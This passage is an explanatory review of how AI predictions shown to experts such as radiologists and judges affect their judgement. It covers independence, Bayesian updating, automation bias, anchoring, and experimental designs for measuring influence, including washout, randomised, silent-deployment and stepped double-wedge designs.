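# Whether human experts stay unbiased when they are part of an AI system's prediction loop

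## The expert's place in a prediction system, and what "unbiased" means

In medicine, the courts and public services, experts increasingly judge cases for which a computer model has already produced a prediction. A doctor may see a probability of disease beside a scan, or a judge may receive a risk score with a case file. These are examples of a prediction loop, in which a model's prediction and an expert's judgement feed into one another or into a joint decision. The usual argument for keeping an expert in the loop is that they will catch the model's mistakes. This only works if the expert brings something of their own to the case, and seeing the prediction may change what they bring. Whether experts stay unbiased in this position depends on what job they do and which of several meanings of "unbiased" is intended.

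In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients, sometimes with the output of a model called CheXpert and sometimes without it. CheXpert is a 2019 image classifier, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, that outputs a probability for each of fourteen common findings. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on the Stanford cases. However, its only input is the image, while a radiologist at work usually also has the referring doctor's note, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

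### Four places for the expert

A hospital with such a model could use the radiologist's judgment as an input. She would record her own probability of pneumonia, and software would combine it with the model's. Agarwal and colleagues note that people may start to report strategically if they know a formula will process their reports, but they leave this problem to later work. For instance, a radiologist who expects the software to discount her opinion could exaggerate it.

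She could instead make her reading without seeing the model's output, with a fixed rule to determine which reading counts or how to combine the two. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argued for a clear separation of roles in a July 2025 journal editorial, which the Radiological Society of North America announced in a press release (RSNA, 2025). Rajpurkar also co-authored the Stanford experiment, so one of the proposal's two advocates helped produce some of the best evidence for it.

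In medicine, the expert most often reviews the AI's output and has the final say. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's flags and 97% of its all-clears. They rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Agreement rates alone can't show which happened. Researchers would also need the same radiologist's reading of the same scan without the flag.

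Finally, the radiologist could label the data used to train or score a model. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York labeled the Stanford cases for scoring. Each used the image and the clinical history to estimate the probability of every finding, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 0.5. Labels used to score a model are called a reference standard. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, "accuracy" in the experiment means agreement with these specialists' averaged judgment.

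One person can have more than one of these roles. A radiologist who sees the model's probability while signing a report is a reviewer. If the hospital later retrains the model on its archived reports, she also becomes a labeller.

### Four properties of a judgement

Let Y be the truth about a case (1 if the disease is present, 0 if it is absent) and M the model's prediction. Let U be the expert's unaided judgement, made without having seen M for that case, and A the expert's aided judgement, made after seeing it.

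A judgement has *no systematic error* if its errors cancel out over many cases, making the average of U − Y zero. A radiologist fails this test if their probabilities of pneumonia average 30% for a group of patients when only 20% have it. Confidence can also be systematically off. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same 227 radiologists over 15 findings and compared each one's average confidence in a yes-or-no call with the share of calls that matched the panel. Someone who is on average 95% sure and 90% right is overconfident, regardless of which calls were wrong. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the AI predictions. The overall gain was small, with mean accuracy of 90.09% unaided and 90.61% aided, and the association was no longer statistically significant when Martin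 measured calibration separately in ten bands of confidence.

*Causal independence* means that the expert's judgement would be the same whatever the model had predicted. U has this property by definition, at least for the case at hand, though months of work beside a model could still have changed the expert's habits. A generally lacks it. When radiologists could see CheXpert's probabilities, the average gap between those probabilities and their own shrank by 18.3%.

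The expert's judgement U and the model's prediction M are *conditionally independent* if, once the truth Y is known, U does not help predict M, so P(M | Y, U) = P(M | Y). For example, a blood test and an X-ray can both be wrong about pneumonia, but if they go wrong for unrelated reasons, a mistake in one does not help predict a mistake in the other.

The expert has *private information* if they have relevant facts that the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the patient's history suggests pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. CheXpert's input does not include information about coughs.

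An expert's judgment can be causally independent of a model's output without being conditionally independent of it. In the Stanford cases, radiologists who had not seen CheXpert's output still gave higher probabilities where CheXpert did, both among the cases the panel had judged negative and among those it had judged positive. The likely reason is that both work from the same image, and a shadow that resembles disease can mislead both. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports the same pattern in an experiment with 69 physicians, who were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI prediction.

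Errors in the answer key could account for some of this overlap. The radiologist and the model would appear to share an error whenever both were right and the panel was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues report similar results with several other versions of the key, including one restricted to cases on which the panel was clear, so errors in the key are unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

Even so, the radiologists had something to add to the model. Within each band of CheXpert predictions, their unaided probabilities were higher for patients who had the finding than for those who did not. They may have just interpreted the image better, which would not require private information in the strict sense. But the experiment also randomised access to the clinical history, and access brought their probabilities 4.0% closer to the panel's answer. On a standard accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing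 and 1 is perfect, the model alone scored 0.85, and a statistically optimal combination of the model and the unaided radiologists scored 0.88.

An expert can be unbiased in one sense and still add nothing to a prediction. One who copies a model free of systematic error has no systematic error either, but adds no information. Neither does a coin toss, though it is independent of the model in both senses. A doctor who sets every probability ten points too high has a systematic error, but she may also be the only one who knows about the cough, and a statistician can subtract the ten points. If she had copied the model's number, no correction to it could recover what she would have thought.

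### When moving towards the prediction is correct

An expert who changes their mind after seeing a good prediction has not thereby become biased. The benchmark is Bayesian updating, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after seeing M = odds before seeing M × likelihood ratio of M

The likelihood ratio is how often the model gives this prediction when the disease is present, divided by how often it does so when the disease is absent, *counting only cases that look the same to the expert as this one*.

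In an invented example, a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 0.25. The model then flags the case, and among patients who look like this one, flags are six times as common with pneumonia as without it. The new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. A radiologist who moves from 20% to 60% is therefore unbiased, even though the change is large. One who stops at 30% has given the flag too little weight, and one who goes to 80% has given it too much, as though the ratio were 16.

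The condition about similar-looking cases matters because the flag may rest largely on the same shadow that had already brought the radiologist to 20%. In that case, the ratio among such patients might be only 2, which would make the correct answer 33%. A radiologist who went to 60% anyway would be showing signal dependence neglect, which means counting the prediction as separate evidence when it rests partly on evidence the expert has already used.

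Agarwal and colleagues work with logarithms of the odds, which turn the multiplication into a sum of two terms, one for the expert's own evidence and one for the model's. Combining them correctly means giving each term a weight of one. A radiologist who did this would be at least as accurate on average with the prediction as without it. In the experiment, seeing the prediction lowered accuracy when the model's probabilities were in the middle of the range, so these radiologists were not combining the evidence correctly.

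A reviewer with the final say therefore needs private information and sound weighing, not causal independence. If A never differed from U, there would be no reason to display M. Causal independence matters for an expert who supplies an input or reads separately, because another person or a piece of software combines her judgement with M. If her judgement already reflects M, the prediction is counted twice. The problem is worse for a labeller, because the model would then be learning partly from its own earlier output.

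### What independence is worth

The value of independence is easiest to calculate when several judgements go into an average. Suppose n equally accurate experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero over many cases, each expert's error has variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

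s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With ten experts and r = 0.1, the variance is 0.19s². With r = 0.5 it is 0.55s², so ten such experts reduce the variance slightly less than two with uncorrelated errors would. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the variance never falls below rs². For one expert and one equally accurate model, n = 2, and the same two correlations give 0.55s² and 0.75s².

The formula applies to shared errors from any source. Experts who have never met can have a high r because they all look at the same image, and showing them all the same prediction is likely to raise it further. r can rise even while each expert becomes more accurate. If a displayed prediction cut each expert's error variance by 30% but raised r from 0.1 to 0.5 (again, invented figures), the average of ten experts would have a variance of 0.7 × 0.55s² = 0.385s², about double its original value. An experiment that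 scores experts one at a time would show only the improvement in individual accuracy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that predictions based on redundant evidence are less accurate than those based on independent evidence of the same quality, yet people tend to be more confident in them because the evidence all agrees. A radiologist may likewise feel more confident when a model agrees with her, even if both judgments rest on the same shadow in the scan.

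### Where the ideas came from

The same article is better known for its account of anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in groups that got 10 and 45 in groups that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Any movement towards the wheel's number was a mistake because the number carried no information about Africa, but a model's prediction does carry information about the outcome. In a prediction loop, anchoring therefore means moving an estimate closer to a displayed value than the information in that value warrants. Researchers often measure movement towards advice as weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves,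 but they cannot tell from this measure alone how much of the movement is anchoring.

A separate line of work began with industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described operators who must check that an automatic control system is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do. Drawing on vigilance research, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators' skills also decay from disuse, so they are out of practice when they must take over in an emergency. She worried that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills learned under manual control, which their successors would never acquire. A reviewer of AI predictions is in much the same position as these operators.

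Aviation researchers named the problem "automation bias" in the 1990s. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in cockpits with electronic displays, used the term for errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of carefully searching for information themselves. These are either omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, or commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

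Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an early experiment on both, with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half had a monitoring aid, a simple alert system unlike a modern learned model. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they had been told that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. The aided group still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, which limits how far the results apply to professionals, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in a later synthesis, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that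 automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices.

The term has since acquired a second meaning. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" to mean giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, whether or not any checking has lapsed. A radiologist may examine the whole image and still defer too much to the AI. People can also err in the other direction through algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's predictions even when they are better than one's own. Agarwal and colleagues associate this idea with 2015 work by Dietvorst and others. They see something similar in their own data, where radiologists moved towards CheXpert's predictions but on the whole gave them too little weight.

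## Experiments that measure whether a prediction changed the judgement

Experts and models often agree because both are right. Suppose a radiologist is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, a model is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases and both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so they agree in 71% even if neither has seen the other's answer. A hospital that finds 71% agreement between its radiologists and its software therefore can't tell from that figure alone whether the software influenced the radiologists.

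If the radiologist and the model agreed in 76% of cases while the prediction was hidden, they would be making errors on the same cases more often than expected by chance. With these accuracies, the agreement rate equals 65% plus twice the share of cases in which both are wrong, so both would be wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of 3%. The radiologist would be wrong in 37% of the cases the model gets wrong, instead of 20%, without any influence from the prediction. If agreement then rose to 86% on similar cases once she could see the prediction, the extra ten points would come from its influence. The increase would not show whether that influence was good, because agreement rises by the same amount whether she adopts a correct answer or a mistake.

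The 71% baseline assumes that the radiologist and the model are each as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. Suppose instead that half the patients are sick, that the radiologist is right on 70% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and that the model is right on 75% and 95%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but conditional independence implies 60% agreement on the sick and 86% on the healthy, or 73% overall. Researchers who used 71% as the baseline would mistake the extra two points for shared errors. Calculating the baseline separately for patients with and without the disease avoids this mistake.

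To measure how a prediction influenced an expert, researchers need the expert's judgement both with and without it, but they can't observe both for the same case at the same moment. An expert who has seen the prediction can't go back to judging without it, and one who has already written down an answer may want to defend it. The available designs address this problem in different ways, and each has weaknesses.

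### Asking before and after the advice

The most direct approach is to ask people for a judgement, show them the prediction, and ask again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as a classic framework that researchers studying human-AI decisions have widely adopted. For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the prediction that a person moved. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 70% and finishes at 55% has a weight of advice of 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, researchers can measure how often people switch and, if they have a reference standard, whether people switched to the right answer.

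Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this design with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations from a set of 21, all of the arm or hand. They judged each image, saw a heatmap of the areas the model had relied on, and judged it again. At the end of each examination, they saw the model's diagnosis with a percentage confidence and gave a final answer. The researchers had trained the model, an image classifier called ResNet-152, on a public collection of about 40,000 X-rays. It had done well on images from that collection but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

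When the model's diagnosis was right, participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% before any feedback to 62.6% after they saw the diagnosis. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%, with students dropping 9.6 points and qualified radiographers 4.3. Students reported that the diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of responses, and qualified radiographers in 19.3%.

The model may not have caused all of this, because people sometimes correct themselves when they look again. Participants also gave their initial answers one image at a time but had seen the whole examination by their final answer, and a fracture may be visible in only one of several views. Rainey and colleagues asked for a judgement of the whole examination just before they revealed the diagnosis, which would have been a better baseline, but they left those answers out of the analysis. The difference between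 the two sets of examinations is more informative than the overall gain, since a fuller view should have helped whether or not the model was right. Accuracy fell where the model was wrong, which suggests that the model influenced participants. However, only nine examinations were involved, and the researchers report statistical significance for the gain but not for the fall.

A control condition in which people take a second look without advice would remove much of the doubt. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar condition. Participants made eight decisions, and for each they gave an initial choice and a confidence rating before any advice arrived. In one condition, two randomly chosen tasks showed only the message "No advice available", after which participants saw the question again and could keep or change their choice.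 The experiment tested how withholding advice affects later acceptance, but these tasks would also show how often people switch without advice. They might understate the rate, because the form came back with the initial choice already filled in.

Asking for a first answer can also change the second one. A doctor who has committed herself to "no fracture" may treat the model's diagnosis differently from a doctor who sees it as soon as she opens the file, and the before-and-after design measures only the committed doctor's response. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that earlier comparisons found similar results whether doctors read a case before seeing the computer's output or had the output from the start, but its own experiment found a larger difference. The paper attributes this to the task, since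 most of the earlier systems were for detection. A doctor looking for suspicious spots combines her list with the computer's in either order. In diagnosis she has to settle on one answer, so the order plausibly matters more.

### Reading the same cases twice, weeks apart

Experts can instead read each case once with the prediction and once without it, separated by a washout period of several weeks so that they forget the case. This still compares two judgements of the same case by the same person, but the expert no longer has their earlier answer in front of them.

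In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists read twenty brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The AI was version 4 of mdbrain, a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms. Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm, and the other ten had only correct marks. The researchers divided the scans into two sets. In the first session, the radiologists read one set with the program and the other without it. In the second, an average of 45 days later, they swapped the sets.

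The three least experienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. Without the program, they rated 19 of 30 falsely marked locations as certainly free of an aneurysm. With it, they gave that rating to only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 for three board-certified radiologists and stayed at 19 for three specialists. The residents also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these false alarms with the program, compared with 9 without it.

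The averages over all nine readers hide most of the differences between groups. Readers correctly cleared 79% of patients without aneurysms both with and without the program, because the residents cleared fewer with it and the other groups cleared more. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 88% to 97% with the program, and almost all of that gain came from the residents, who went from 69% to 100%. The program therefore helped the residents most and also misled them most. The groups were tiny, though. The statistical test for the residents treated 30 ratings from three people as 30 separate observations, so it is weak evidence about residents elsewhere.

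A washout design fails if readers remember the cases. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 110 experiments in which people read medical images. Of the 68 in which memory could have distorted the results, 46 had a time gap between readings, and 15 used an order of conditions that could have created memory bias. There is no agreed length for the gap. *Bringing light to the reading room*, a comparison of bright and dim reading rooms, cites a 2011 finding that readers clearly recognised images they had seen a short time before. Its own readings were more than six months apart.

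The order of the sessions can also bias the comparison. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers assessed every chest X-ray without the model and then, a month later, with it. If they had improved at the task in the meantime, the improvement would look like an effect of the model. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* used the opposite order, with 180 aided readings first and the unaided ones at least two weeks later, so practice would make the aid look worse. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by including both kinds of reading in each session.

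Some studies combine both approaches. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray without and then with computer assistance, and repeated this a month later with a different version of the software. Each radiologist therefore read every image four times. The case order was not random, and the paper acknowledges that the analysis did not control for repeated exposure.

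### Randomising experts or cases

Researchers can avoid having experts judge the same case more than once by showing predictions to one randomly chosen group of experts and not to another. The groups are alike on average, so if they judge similar cases differently, seeing the predictions is the likely cause. This design also lets experts use the model for months, as they would at work.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Researchers randomised by decision-maker in 189 of them. Of these, 124 kept each person in one condition throughout, and 65 had each person work both with and without the algorithm. Another 21 trials used before-and-after comparisons without randomisation.

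The main weakness of comparing separate groups is that experts differ from one another. If radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a comparison of ten aided with ten unaided radiologists has a standard error of about 3.6 points, however many cases each of them reads. An effect of four points would be hard to distinguish from a chance difference between the groups.

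Aided and unaided doctors can also influence each other's decisions. An unaided doctor may hear from an aided one that the software is unreliable, or the two may compete for the same intensive-care beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites or teams when this is likely, but only 11 of the 274 trials did so. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, proposes that experimenters also assign advisers to students at random. Without that step, researchers who find a benefit cannot easily separate the algorithm's contribution from the adviser's.

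Alternatively, a computer can decide at random for each case whether to show the prediction. Researchers can then compare each expert's judgements with and without it, so differences in skill between experts matter much less. Wang and Baiocchi found 52 trials that randomised by decision, with a median of 27.5 decision-makers, compared with 100.5 in those that randomised by person. A pretrial experiment in Wisconsin had only one judge, who saw a risk score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones.

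An expert who sees predictions for half of her cases may not be unaided on the other half, because she may have learned how the model responds to a certain kind of shadow or got used to relying on the model.

### Planting errors and varying the prediction

Influence is easiest to see when the model is wrong, but a model with 85% accuracy makes only about three errors in twenty cases. Experimenters therefore often choose cases with errors, as Kim and colleagues did, or make the errors themselves. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the researchers drew boxes on chest X-rays by hand to simulate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told three radiologists that the boxes were AI outputs.

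A model's real errors tend to occur on images that also mislead people, so experts would misjudge some of those images even without advice. An experimenter can put an invented error on an easy image, where an expert's mistake is more clearly due to the advice. However, a box over an obviously healthy part of the lung may look absurd and make the expert suspicious of all the other boxes.

Even an expert who weighed the evidence perfectly would sometimes follow a wrong prediction, so when experts lose accuracy on planted errors, it does not necessarily mean they are biased. The overall effect depends on how the losses compare with the gains at the model's real error rate. Suppose that seeing the prediction raises accuracy by 4 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 points when it is wrong. With a model that is right 85% of the time, accuracy rises by about 1 point overall (0.85 × 4 − 0.15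 × 15). In an experiment where half the predictions are wrong, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by 5.5 points.

To test causal independence directly, experimenters have to vary what the model predicts. They might show the same X-ray to two random groups of radiologists, with a displayed probability of 30% for one and 60% for the other. If the groups' average answers were 35% and 47%, each extra percentage point displayed would have moved the answers by 0.4 points. If the judgements were causally independent of the prediction, that figure would be zero. Comparing shown with hidden predictions is a less specific test, because seeing any prediction could make people look longer or hurry.

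The control group in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* received a simple version of this treatment, in which the advice recommended the alternative option on two randomly selected tasks. This deception is acceptable in a laboratory but not in the care of real patients. A hospital could instead choose at random between two genuine models of similar accuracy and examine the cases where they differ. Like weight of advice, this would measure how far judgements follow the prediction, but not whether they follow it too far.

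### Keeping a silent record

A hospital can also run the model on every case and store its predictions without showing them to anyone. This "silent" deployment provides the 76% in the opening example and an estimate of how far the expert and the model share errors before either has influenced the other. On its own, it cannot measure how predictions change the expert's judgement, because the expert has not seen any. The same records can later help test whether the expert has private information.

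Wang and Baiocchi point out that if the system stores the model's recommendation, the analyst has it even when the expert could not see it. This record is more useful if the system randomises whether the expert sees the recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision *yielding* if the expert would disagree with the model when its recommendation is hidden but agree when it is visible. If seeing the recommendation never turns agreement into disagreement, the share of yielding decisions is the agreement rate when the recommendation is visible minus the rate when it is hidden.

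In the opening example this is 86% − 76% = 10%. Suppose the expert's accuracy also rose from 80% to 84%. Each switch either corrected a mistake or introduced one, so 7 of the 10 points were corrections and 3 were new mistakes, for a net gain of 4. If some experts distrusted the model and did the opposite of what it recommended, the true amount of switching would be larger.

Predictions that are recorded but hidden from the experts need to cover the same period as those displayed. A hospital that hid its model's predictions in spring and showed them in autumn would be comparing different patients, and perhaps doctors with different workloads. It would do better to keep hiding the prediction on a random sample of cases after the launch. In the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, a hidden sample would have shown whether the radiologists' unaided readings agreed with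 the tool more often as they came to reject fewer of its flags.

### Experts who change with use

All of this becomes harder if using the model changes the expert. Wang and Baiocchi designed their framework for that possibility. They define four effects, each comparing the results of two histories of exposure at the same point in time. The numbers in the table are invented and show correct decisions out of 100.

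| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | seeing the model for the first time now, against never having seen it | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation | having seen it all along, against seeing it for the first time now | 78 − 86 = −8 |
| Global | having seen it all along, against never having seen it | 78 − 80 = −2 |
| Skilling | having just lost it after long use, against never having seen it | 77 − 80 = −3 |

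The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the result for first-time users cancels out. Here that is +6 − 8 = −2. A short trial with newcomers would find a benefit of six points, but a hospital that relied on it would end up two points worse off once its doctors were used to the model. Someone who saw only the −2 might dismiss the model as useless and miss that doctors did well with it at first, before something went wrong.

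A positive immediate effect followed by negative habituation could mean either that the doctors had stopped checking the model's answers or that they had grown tired of false alarms and stopped paying attention to them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. The agreement rates should also help, since they would normally rise in the first case and fall in the second.

If a model's benefit shrinks between January and June, its users may have become habituated to it, but the patients or the general experience of the staff may also have changed. The trend is the sum of habituation and the change in the model's immediate effect. Researchers can only separate the two if some experts see the model for the first time in June.

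The skilling effect concerns experts' unaided judgement. A negative value means that experts who have used the model now do worse without it than colleagues who never had it. Using the model has therefore changed their unaided answers, which limits every design that takes its baseline from experienced users.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called the *stepped double wedge* to measure all four effects. Some experts have the model throughout and some never have it. Of the others, some gain the model and some lose it, at staggered times. At any point after the start, a researcher can therefore find experts with each of the four histories. A trial with five periods needs at least ten experts to fill every group, and Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for dividing a larger number among the groups to limit the worst-case error.

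Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review (18.6%) took steps to measure how the effect changed with repeated use or whether anything carried over after the algorithm was removed, although some people in every trial used the algorithm more than once. The count is approximate because an AI tool called Elicit did the search and initial coding, and one researcher checked the extracted data, changing the entry for repeated exposure in 36 cases. But only a very large error would change the conclusion that most trials ignore these effects.

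### How the design can distort the result

Carry-over distorts results most when researchers randomise case by case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes three ways a trial's design could affect a judge's willingness to follow recommendations. She might follow them more as she sees them more often. She might follow them less if too many cases are labelled high-risk, because her capacity to act on those labels is limited, or after she sees the system make mistakes.

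To illustrate the first situation, suppose an algorithm recommends detention 20 percentage points more often than judges would choose it themselves. When a judge and the algorithm disagree, she follows it with probability 0.3 + 0.4*e*, where *e* is the share of her cases in which she sees its recommendation. If she sees every recommendation, she follows it in 70% of disagreements, and detention rises by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. In a trial that shows it in half her cases, she follows it in 50% of the disagreements where it appears, so the estimated rise is 10 points. That estimate is correct for a judge who sees half the recommendations, but no one plans to use the algorithm that way. If the problem is instead limited capacity, the trial overestimates the effect of showing every recommendation.

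Raji and Liu applied such assumptions to data from the Wisconsin pretrial experiment. In their simulations, different ways of dividing the scores among judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The models generated the judges' responses, so the results show only how wrong an estimate could be. The original researchers had tested for spillover between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have found the kind they modelled, because their simulated judge responds to the overall share of cases with a visible score, and reshuffling the order of the cases, as the test does, leaves that share unchanged.

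Wang and Baiocchi calculate the same sort of error for accuracy. In one of their models, experts agree with the algorithm more as they gain exposure to it. In a long trial that shows predictions in a random share *p* of cases, the error in the estimated global effect approaches

−(1 − *p*)(2*m* − 1)*b*

where *m* is the algorithm's accuracy and *b* is the increase in the probability of agreement that full exposure would bring. With *p* = 0.5, *m* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.2, the trial would understate the benefit by 7 percentage points. This model assumes that growing deference is unrelated to whether the algorithm is right in the particular case, which is why more deference to a good algorithm always helps. An expert with private information could easily lose accuracy by deferring more.

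The stepped double wedge removes the bias but makes the estimate considerably less precise. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of the same model, it estimated the global effect with less total error than case-by-case randomisation only when there were more than about 175 decision-makers if carry-over was strong (*b* = 0.2), or more than about 3,700 if it was weak (*b* = 0.05). The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. For a small trial that only needs the global effect, they suggest simply comparing experts who always have the AI model with experts who never do.

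### Differences between trials and ordinary work

The results of even a well-randomised trial may not hold in practice, and three-quarters of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

One reason is that error rates in practice can differ from those in an experiment. In the aneurysm study, every scan had at least one AI mark, and about half had a false alarm. Kim and colleagues estimate that with a 2% rate of aneurysms and typical published accuracy, an AI system would raise a false alarm on 16.2% of scans. On those figures, false alarms would outnumber true ones by almost nine to one. Radiologists who met that ratio every day would probably become more sceptical of the marks than the readers in the experiment, who had also seen five correct examples beforehand to build their trust. That scepticism might make them miss real aneurysms. Rainey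 and colleagues' participants lost some trust after three examinations with a poor model. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. *Discretion in the Loop* warns that a change in the false-positive rate after a trial could affect how much people rely on the tool.

The choice of cases and readers can distort results in similar ways. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review of imaging experiments, found that 67% used extra criteria to choose cases, for example to include more difficult ones, and 69% had fewer than ten readers.

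People who know they are in an experiment may also check more carefully. Kim and colleagues did not tell participants how the study worked or what mix of cases it contained, but participants knew they were looking for aneurysms, and the researchers think they were probably more thorough than usual. If so, the study underestimates how often busy radiologists would accept a false alarm.

It is harder to tell how the absence of real consequences affects the results. No patient depended on the answers of Rainey and colleagues' participants, 43% of whom took part on a mobile phone and only 3% on a diagnostic workstation. Real stakes might make people rely on a model less, but they could also make them rely on it more. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said that in practice they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences.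 An experiment without stakes could therefore understate the model's influence on decisions such as ordering another scan.

Finally, the reference standard must be independent of the model. If the specialists who decide the correct answers have seen the model's output, they may adopt some of its errors, and experts who follow the model will then look more accurate than they are. Rainey and colleagues were fairly safe from this because their X-rays and reports came from an earlier Australian project with ethics approval from 2011, well before their training data existed. In the aneurysm study, two senior neuroradiologists reviewed the scans independently and agreed on all twenty, but Kim and colleagues do not say whether the two had seen the program's marks. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies* took another sensible precaution by keeping the radiologists who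 had set the reference standard out of the reader panel.

### A minimal protocol

The smallest stepped double wedge has two periods and four groups, so a single large department or a few small ones can run it. The following version assumes 20 experts who make yes-or-no decisions and a model that does not change during the study.

1. Take cases in the proportions in which they normally arrive. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends readers who are typical of those in practice and who do not know how common the disease is in the sample. If the model makes too few errors to study, add more cases with errors and give them less weight in the overall results.
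2. Ask at least two specialists to set the reference standard without seeing the model's output, and keep them out of the panel.
3. Run the model silently while every expert judges about 40 cases. Record each expert's answer and confidence. Calculate how often expert and model agree, and compare this with the rate that conditional independence would imply, separately for positive and negative cases.
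4. Divide the experts at random into four groups of five. For several weeks, show the predictions to two groups and hide them from the other two, but store all of them.
5. Then switch one group of each kind, so that one group sees the predictions for the first time and another loses them. Have all four groups judge 40 new cases. Keep this period short, because the new users will soon start to habituate as well.
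6. Calculate the four effects from this final period, both for accuracy and for agreement with the model. Report separate results for cases in which the model was right and cases in which it was wrong. In the statistical analysis, allow for the fact that judgements by the same expert resemble each other.

Each group contributes 200 judgements to the final comparison. A difference between 76% and 86% agreement would be about 2.6 standard errors if all judgements were independent. If the experts' agreement rates also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be about 2, which is barely enough to detect the influence. Subtracting each expert's agreement rate in the silent phase may help if those rates are stable. A change in accuracy from 80% to 84% would be only about one standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need more than 1,400 judgements per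 group, even before allowing for differences between experts. A single department can therefore test whether a displayed prediction changes its experts' judgements, but it will usually need to pool data with others to test whether the change makes them more accurate.

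## Anchoring: how a displayed number pulls an estimate

A displayed prediction can change an expert's judgement through anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated with a wheel of fortune. Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring, and these lead to different expectations about experts.

### Two explanations

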